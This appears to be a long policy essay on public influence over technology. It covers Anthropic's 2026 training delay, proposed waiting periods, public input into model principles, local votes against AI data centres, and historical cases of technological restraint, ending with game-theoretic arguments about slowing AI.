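Anthropic was the only leading company to announce a slowdown of its own in 2026 that went beyond dealing with a particular failure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement on 30 November as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei, the CEO, had called for slower development. Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data.

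According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic wanted the delay mainly to have more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

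However, a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median effect of only two to three days on when dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because only the training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better training methods, running smaller experiments and improving their existing models. When the run begins in January, it can use what they have learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one they would have started earlier. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them in those six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that research would have been 6% faster with the new model than with the current one. Over 42 days, the researchers would lose 42 × 0.06,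 or about two and a half days of research.

Much of a model's improvement also comes after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the usual measure of pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Anthropic itself has pointed out that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

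One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one model and planned to spend several weeks on the later stages anyway. Amodei's statement that the company had "delayed" the run counts against this, but outsiders can't check the original schedule. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

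The forecast estimates how long the delay postpones danger, which was only part of the delay's purpose. If better security prevents a rival from stealing the model, or better alignment prevents an accident, the six weeks may have been worthwhile even if they postponed powerful AI by only three days. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause, so a low estimate supports its case. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because a company that keeps its researchers and computers busy has slowed only one part of its work.

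Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He proposed that a law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The forecasters give these estimates:

| Measure | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
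| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait for each new AI model would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The total delay would exceed 60 days because each model would arrive later, and so would its help in building the next. It would still be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model during each wait, and that model would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock consider four months too little, since Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two.

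OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another kind of limit, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but list several weaknesses. A company could cheat, for example by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, and so appear very weak, yet might be extremely capable. Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would therefore limit research on training methods as well.

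Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as it can and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make AI safe, and an opinion poll cannot settle that.

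There is little sign that public opinion caused the delay, though it may have made the delay easier to announce. Amodei gave technical reasons, and he has argued for caution since long before AI was a political issue. His proposed law would come closer to what poll respondents want. It would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and would also bind Anthropic's American rivals.

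### Asking the public how models should behave

Some AI companies have asked the public a different question, which is how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, voted on principles online and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

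The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. They then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

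Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3. This effect is small but real, because many people used those models, and it is easier to trace than the effects of most public consultations.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, which it called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed or clarified some passages and left others alone, explaining its reasons.

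Both exercises let people influence something they can judge well from their own experience, such as whether an answer is fair or insulting. The exercises also cost the companies very little and didn't conflict with profit or the race, because a model that follows the public's principles takes about as long to build as any other and may attract more customers.

The companies decided what to ask, as the organisers of such exercises usually do, and they could ignore the answers. James Sullivan also gave the Cambridge residents a narrow question in 1976, but they could advise the city against allowing the experiments, and the council could have enforced that advice. The people who voted on Claude's principles could not advise Anthropic to delay or cancel the training of its next model.

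## Data centres: local votes against the buildings AI needs

An AI company can train a model without outside permission, but the data centres it uses need land, a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Councils decide whether farmland may become industrial land, utilities decide when they can supply the power, and some towns control the water. In many American states, residents who dislike a council's decision can collect signatures to force a public vote on it. These are chokepoints, like the permit that Somerville refused the Genetics Institute, and people can use them even if they have no influence over the company's research.

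### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centres, and almost every result went against the industry. CNBC and Ballotpedia each counted 41 measures in ten states. Voters favoured limits in 40 of Ballotpedia's 41, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a wider list of 47 measures. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Its average share depended on the kind of measure:

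| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

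Lundry concludes that people vote more firmly against a specific data centre than for a procedural measure. Different towns voted on each kind of question, so the averages alone can't prove this. A Stockton University poll that Lundry cites is better evidence, because it asked the same New Jersey voters three versions of a question. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

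Places that held votes were not typical, since most had a developer wanting to build there or an organised opposition. But national polls also show strong opposition to nearby data centres. In a Gallup survey from March, seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that far fewer opposed a nuclear plant. Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that many people are still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

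### Wilmington and Harwood

Amazon wanted to build a $4 billion data centre on 471 acres in Wilmington, Ohio, a city of just under 13,000 people. Residents heard about it only in late 2025. WYSU (2025) quotes a speaker at a public meeting who complained that officials had annexed and rezoned the land before anyone knew of a project. In February 2026, the council rezoned four more parcels nearby, over 545 acres in all, from rural residential to light industrial, against the advice of planning officials, according to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*.

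An organiser says in WCPO's *Wilmington voters to decide the fate of industrial rezoning for data centers* that opponents collected 1,529 signatures in about 25 days to force a referendum on the four rezonings. In November, about 80% of voters chose to overturn each one. Lundry notes that the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the vote mainly blocked later developers from using the rezonings.

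The referendum did not cover Amazon's project, which some residents were fighting in court. They argued that the city had not given the public the notice Ohio law requires before a zoning change. In July, a federal judge barred the city from deciding on Amazon's plan until it had repeated three zoning steps (WYSO, *Federal judge*, 2026). By then, the families who sued had spent $54,000 on legal fees. The city soon scheduled a new hearing, so the order may only delay the project. Residents also backed another ballot measure, but the Ohio Supreme Court blocked it in September (Shakur, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*, 2026).

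Other Ohio towns also voted after an important decision had been made. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier. Trenton voted 80–20 to limit new data centres to 25 megawatts, but a larger developer's project was already under construction (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

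The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a city of about 940 people, which rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved any large industrial project. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor said the rules could have applied to other businesses and would have cost a small city too much.

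Harwood residents learned of the data centre about three weeks before construction began, although the mayor had already signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters of the measure on planning procedure blame their defeat on a campaign against it. Perhaps people in Harwood had also come to accept the data centre, but a vote on procedure is poor evidence of that.

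### Electricity bills or AI itself

The reasons for opposition matter because a developer can address complaints about electricity bills by paying more of the costs, but can do little to satisfy people who object to AI itself.

Bills seem to be the most common worry. In an October survey by TrueDot.ai, which Lundry cites, 23% of voters said their main concern about data centres was higher electricity bills, 15% said harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer that people object to bills. But *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, by Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) of the California Institute of Technology, also found that electricity use was the biggest concern.

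The worry about electricity bills is reasonable. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover other costs, such as local power lines.

An experiment at the University of Virginia suggests that attitudes to AI also affect how people see data centres. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills on their advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centres by what they thought of the AI industry. Many opponents also have no local grievance. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of them knew of a data centre near their home.

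Others resent having no say. In a July poll for an advocacy group, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 80% agreed that large technology companies had too much power over communities in negotiations over data centres. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise a successful ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, doesn't oppose AI. In The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), she says there would have been less opposition if developers had not received tax breaks while residents had so little protection or input. Bills and resentment probably explain more of the vote than fear of AI, though dislike of the industry may make people more likely to believe a data centre will harm them.

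People can also want AI development to continue without wanting a data centre near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) summarises a CNBC poll in which 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of home. So at least 26% of them wanted development to continue but would not support a data centre nearby, much as many Swedes favour nuclear power while Karlshamn refused a reactor. Among all voters, 63% did not want a data centre nearby and 13% did.

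Support for a moratorium also weakens when people hear of an alternative. In the Axios poll, 49% supported a halt to new data centres and 16% opposed it. When ARI's pollsters offered a choice, 23% preferred a moratorium, while 57% preferred clear rules with community input and protection against higher bills. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports an October poll in which support for statewide moratoria softened if AI companies promised to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm.

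People find a promise easier to believe in a poll than from a developer who has already kept secrets. In Upper Sandusky, Smartland Energy proposed a gas plant that would sell power directly to a data centre, giving it its own supply, but nearly 77% of voters still approved the ban.

### Cancellations and moratoria

Several firms count the projects that opposition has stopped or delayed. The figures below come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

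| Period | Who counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | 25 cancelled | at least 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 blocked or stalled | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 cancelled | $64 billion |

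The larger totals include projects that may still go ahead. Even a refusal does not always stop a project. Fortune reports that Saline, Michigan, turned down a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the refusal. Still, cancellations have increased, from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and 16 in one quarter of 2026. Local governments stopped 11 of those 16 by refusing permission or banning data centres through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

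States have begun to act too. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill and wanted the new business. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had called data centres a local decision, according to Heatmap. But by September she had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, as a link in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) shows. Campaigners in Ohio hope to put a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to a vote in 2027.

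The most important result was in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott in November after promising to halt new data centres until the state passed laws on their effects, in a legislative session that ends in mid-2027. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American capacity due in 2028. With the other states where Democrats won included, nearly two-thirds of that year's capacity could face delays. Most data centres due in 2027 are already under construction, and most political analysts do not expect a permanent block.

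It is harder to say how much data centres helped such candidates. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half first had to say whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes.

TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that Trump accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty. In 2025 he had ordered federal agencies to speed up permits and offer federal land, which can help developers avoid local zoning. Companies have been more conciliatory. The day after the election, an industry group pledged to be open about projects and not to drain local power and water supplies. OpenAI has been renaming its data centres "compute campuses" and promising benefits to nearby towns.

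### How much blocked capacity would slow AI

To slow AI, opponents would have to stop capacity faster than companies can replace it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose American data centres add AI capacity at the same rate, and opponents remove a share f of each year's additions, which nobody replaces. The build-out then runs late by

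delay = 9 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f)) months

| Share of new capacity blocked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 21% | 3 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 67% | 14 months |

If opponents block the same share of new capacity each year, additions still grow 2.5-fold a year but reach any given level later. To slow growth to a doubling each year, opponents would have to block 20% of new capacity in the first year, 36% in the second and 49% in the third.

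If a three-month delay counts as noticeable, opponents would need to block about 21% of new capacity. S&P Global puts the electricity demand of American data centres at 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, about 18 gigawatts (28%) more than in 2025. At that rate of growth, opponents would have to permanently block almost 4 gigawatts a year.

Recent cancellations look large enough to do that. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 averaged about 0.19 gigawatts each. If the 16 cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 were of similar size, they came to 3 gigawatts, or 12 gigawatts a year at that pace. But developers propose many more data centres than they build, and can often move a cancelled one. Nobody has measured how much of the cancelled capacity would have failed anyway or reappears elsewhere. If that share is three-quarters, the real loss is 3 gigawatts a year and the delay is a little over two months.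 If it is nine-tenths, the delay is less than a month.

The S&P figure covers all data centres, so the growth in AI capacity alone is smaller and a given loss would matter more. But companies short of power can put their newest chips, which do more computing per watt, in the sites they already have. A long halt in Texas would have a larger effect than scattered cancellations. If two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 opened six months late, American additions would run almost four months behind, assuming the same growth rate. AI research would probably slow by less, because it does not depend only on computing power.

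### Moving elsewhere or paying more

A data centre that trains AI can be a long way from its users, so a developer refused by one town can try another. The United States has more than 19,000 cities and towns, and fewer than fifty voted on data centres in November. Some places want the tax revenue, as Jay did. But developers need a strong power supply, which rules out many sites. Opponents are also now organised in 49 states. Business Journal Daily reported that a developer linked to a proposed data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, also pursued one in Pekin, Illinois, and that Pekin turned it down too.

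Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. But foreign sites have limits too. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s because the network was under strain. American officials may also hesitate to let the most advanced chips and models leave the country. Building abroad will therefore probably replace some of the lost capacity, but slowly.

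Whether moving a data centre counts as a success depends on what voters wanted. If it goes to Texas instead of Wilmington, someone in Wilmington who was worried about noise is better off, but someone worried about superintelligence has gained almost nothing.

Opposition can also make data centres more expensive, as it did with reactors, but the effect is probably weaker. Suppose a campus costs $40 billion, including $28 billion for chips and other equipment. If residents' demands make the land, buildings and power connections 25% more expensive, the total rises by $3 billion, or 7.5%. A company that expects enormous profits from AI would probably pay that. American reactor builders also lost experience when orders stopped, but chip makers will keep gaining it because an Ohio referendum does not affect their factories.

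Higher costs could still change what companies build. Developers who must pay for their own electricity have more reason to use efficient chips, choose places with spare power or build their own plants, although gas plants would lead to complaints about air pollution instead of bills. Size limits could have a larger effect. Ohio campaigners want a limit of 25 megawatts, which would still allow many ordinary data centres but rule out the huge ones that companies use to train frontier AI. The gas plant proposed for Upper Sandusky would have produced 150 megawatts, six times that limit, for a single data centre.

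## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The data centre votes are the most recent of eight cases in which people tried to influence a technology. The table compares all eight cases, with results up to December 2026.

| Case | What people wanted | Means | Substitute | Chokepoint | Rivals outside the jurisdiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in Cambridge | Safety and a say | Council vote, residents' board | None as good | City permission | Laboratories in other towns and countries | Delayed about 6 months; conditioned from 1977, with a lapse |
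| Nuclear power | Fewer reactors, or none | Referendums, protests, lawsuits | Coal, gas, imports | Sites and licences | Builders in France, China and elsewhere | Stopped for 48 years in Austria and 36 in Italy; delayed elsewhere |
| GM crops in Europe | No GM food, or labels on it | Threat to shop elsewhere, Swiss vote | Ordinary seed | Supermarket shelves, EU approval | Farmers in the Americas | Growing almost stopped for 28 years; imports of animal feed continued |
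| Embryo technologies | Treatment of disease, no cloning | Laws, scientists' disapproval | Donated eggs, embryo screening | Clinic licences | Clinics abroad | IVF conditioned in Britain since 1990; cloning stopped for almost 30 years |
| Stem cells in California, solar power in Germany | More of both | Ballot measures, price guarantee | Reprogrammed adult cells; coal and gas | None needed | Other states; Chinese factories | Redirected for 20 years or more |
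| Social media and chatbots | Limits for children | Polls, Australian age limit | None while friends stay | Opening an account | Few, since foreign platforms must also obey | Weakly conditioned for a year |
| Frontier AI | Slower, safer development | Polls, open letters, state laws | None | None for training | Chinese developers | Lightly conditioned for 11 months; no clear delay |
| Data centres | None nearby, lower bills | Local votes, zoning | Other sites | Land, power, water | Other towns, states and countries | Some projects stopped; national delay probably under 3 months |

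### Five explanations

People give up a technology most easily when something else does the same job. This explains why Europeans refused GM seed but kept importing GM feed, and why no country with a leading AI company has given up frontier AI. Gene splicing fits this pattern least well, because Cambridge imposed conditions that lasted for decades even though no other method was as good. A lack of substitutes makes it harder for people to refuse a technology outright, but they can still attach conditions to it.

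Chokepoints matter partly because they change what happens when nobody acts. A company may train an AI model unless a legislature forbids it, but it may not build a reactor until a regulator licenses it. The EU's moratorium on GM crops needed no law because governments could block new crops by withholding approval. Human cloning fits this explanation worst, since no authority controls a step that every cloner in the world must take. The incentives of whoever controls the chokepoint also matter. Supermarkets gained by closing theirs, while social media platforms would not.

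Visible local harm helps people organise, as it did against reactors and data centres. GM crops fit this pattern least well. No one could identify a European shopper harmed by them, and the Swiss extended their moratorium after their own scientists found no particular danger. After Germany's reactors closed, smoke from its coal plants probably killed hundreds of people a year, but it caused much less protest than the reactors had.

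The Collingridge dilemma implies that the public has most influence while a technology is young. Cloning and gene splicing fit this well. Nuclear power fits it worst, because Austrians stopped a plant that was ready to start and Germans closed reactors that had run for decades. These late changes were expensive, as Collingridge expected.

Restraint is easier to predict from whether the people who can block a technology share in its gains than from whether one company or country can collect most of them. Cambridge residents stopped objecting to biotechnology companies when the city needed the taxes. American farmers saved work by planting GM soya, while European shoppers gained almost nothing from it. Data centres are the worst fit for the idea that concentrated gains make restraint harder, because AI companies expect enormous profits and still lost nearly every local vote.

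The most plausible explanation is that the public tends to succeed when it controls a step that developers cannot avoid, either directly or through a shop or politician who needs its support, and when it gains little by letting them proceed. But eight cases are too few to test this properly. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 possible combinations, so the table can cover at most a quarter of them, and it is easy to find a pattern when one already knows the results.

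### Geoengineering

Two studies by AI Impacts describe restraint that may have been much more expensive. One is about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it.

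AI Impacts considered who might have been tempted to cool the Earth. A coastal city can build sea walls for the same money or less. An oil company might protect its market by slowing global warming, but the gain would barely cover the cost and the company could face a backlash. A worldwide group of countries would gain most, but would first have to agree on how much cooling they wanted. That leaves large countries acting alone. AI Impacts estimates that each would gain about $10 billion a year, which is roughly 0.03% of national income for the United States.

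The estimate may be too low, because AI Impacts based it on what countries now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A country that received a tenth of the worldwide benefit would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by mid-century. But most of that gain is in the future, and the particles would take effect within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting. The lack of deployment is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

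The lack of research is better evidence, because experiments are cheap. AI Impacts found that scientists had twice planned to test the method outdoors since 2010, and that neither test took place. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a Harvard balloon flight after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected, even though the flight would not have released particles. The opponents were small organised groups and climate scientists, and most of the public had probably never heard of the plan.

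This restraint is now weakening. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes a start-up that hopes to sell its particles to governments. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former United Nations official who says policymakers are considering the idea in private. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly want a strategic advantage from solar geoengineering. However, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

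Some of the opposition also rests on false beliefs. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, partly because some residents think aircraft already spray them with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes such bans, arguing that scientists should be free to find out geoengineering's faults as well as its merits.

### Human challenge trials

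In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of vaccinated volunteers, which gives an answer in about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in such trials. Researchers ran one, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

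AI Impacts' study of these trials, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that they could have brought vaccines forward by two months. One estimate puts the pandemic's cost to the United States at $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, so two months would have been worth $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. By the same method, two months would have saved about 100,000 American lives, but a comparison of deaths before and after vaccination gives 20,000.

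Even the two-month saving is doubtful. It depends on researchers finishing their preparation by July 2020, but AI Impacts also says that preparation takes at least eight months. If researchers had started when the virus's genome appeared in January 2020, they would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. To save much time, they would have had to skip the preparation and put volunteers in greater danger.

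AI Impacts is also unsure who was tempted. According to the study, Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa doubts this in AI Impacts' summary of its cases, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and a company that released its vaccine two months later might have sold about as many doses.

Ethics boards shared the decision with the companies, because a board must approve each trial. Boards get blamed for a trial that harms volunteers but get little credit for one that saves lives, so they have good reason to be cautious. In the United States, Congress required such boards by law in 1974, after public anger about experiments such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The preferences of an earlier generation had thus shaped medical research, but by 2020 the public may have been less cautious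 than the boards. David Broockman and colleagues surveyed people in eight countries that year and found that 75% preferred challenge trials to standard ones.

### Lists of abandoned technologies

Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases is the largest collection of restrained technologies. The examples in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay include nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains, radioactive dust weapons, and a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

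The public had little to do with many of these decisions. Maas finds that officials often cancelled projects because of cost, rivalry between departments or a change of government, and that public pressure, treaties or concern about risk mattered in only a few cases. The causes can also be hard to separate. In the early 1960s the US military put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers protested, and the military did not continue the project, but communications satellites had also made it unnecessary.

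Lists like this can make restraint look too common. AI Impacts found its cases by searching for technologies that people seemed to have resisted, which misses every technology that people opposed without success. Most of Maas's examples involve only one or two countries, whose restraint may not have delayed the technology elsewhere.

Maas warns of the opposite bias, which comes from looking only at technologies that exist. Suppose the public seriously opposed 100 technologies and stopped 20. Calculating the success rate requires counting both groups, because the abandoned technologies include only the opposition's successes and the existing ones include only its failures.

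All eight cases in the table became famous controversies, which excludes any technology that a town quietly refused or accepted. A fair test would instead follow every technology that people were arguing about in, say, 1970, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Whether policy follows opinion

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used a better sample to study a broader question. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans about a specific change in national policy. They estimated what people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income wanted, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

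Middle-income opinion predicted policy on its own, but its effect almost disappeared after controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time. When four in five did, the government adopted it about 45% of the time. Many news reports described the result as proof that America was an oligarchy.

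Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. When two groups agree this often, it is hard to tell which one the government is responding to. The middle class may often get what it wants only because richer people want it too, so this result doesn't prove that the middle class has influence. But it makes the claim that ordinary people have no influence much less certain.

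In both sides' data, even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time. This result may matter more for technology, because American government makes any change difficult and slowing down AI needs a new law. Where a developer needs a permit, the same inertia works in the public's favour. Referendums and boycotts bypass the legislature, so Gilens and Page's findings barely apply to them.

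### Slowing a technology down

Grace questions the usual argument against slowing AI down, which is that developers are in a race that none of them can leave. Grace uses a different game from the two-developer race described earlier. Two players can each build a dangerous AI or hold back. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If either builds, there is a probability p of a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone gains 10 and the other loses 10.

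Building alone is then worth 9 − 20p on average, while holding back together is worth 0. If the rival builds, building as well is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10. The best choice therefore depends on the danger:

| Probability of disaster | Best choice if the rival holds | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold | Hold |

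In the middle range, each player does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Two players who trust each other can hold back without penalty. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. If the loss from disaster were 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. The typical machine learning researcher in a survey Grace mentions put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, so reasonable people could disagree about which game they are in.

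The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. If the country expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too, but if the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway. But in a situation like this, known as a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and lasting public support for caution could make a government's promise to hold back more believable.

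Restraint also delays any benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that other dangers such as engineered pandemics carry a 0.1% annual risk of ending civilisation or permanently ruining its prospects. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks researchers could achieve such a reduction each year for at least a few years. Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive now, also finds that a short delay can be worthwhile, but generally not one of a decade or more.

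Grace gives two replies to the common objection that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will overtake them. The first is that safety research can also help rivals, so a developer may do more good by improving everyone's safety than by trying to win. The second is that countries with different cultures have sometimes shown similar caution without a treaty, as with genetic changes to humans.

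AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that an industry restricted in one country doesn't automatically move abroad. Most innovation takes place in a few cities, which are hard to reproduce. Two of China's newest kinds of reactor, for example, follow American and German experiments from the 1960s. But BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to America when Europeans rejected GM crops, and AI researchers can work remotely and copy a finished model across a border in minutes.

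Carlsmith takes the objection more seriously than Grace does and calculates how quickly a rival might catch up. By one estimate, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. A rival with a share s of the leader's computing power would then match a leader that had stopped after

8 × log₂(1 ÷ s) months

A rival with 10% of the computing power would need about 27 months, and one with 1% about 53. These estimates are uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would put the first figure between 17 and 47 months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need computers for their experiments, but AI that helps with research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that countries could probably enforce a pause of a few years by controlling chips, but might not manage one that lasted decades.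 Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a secret research team.

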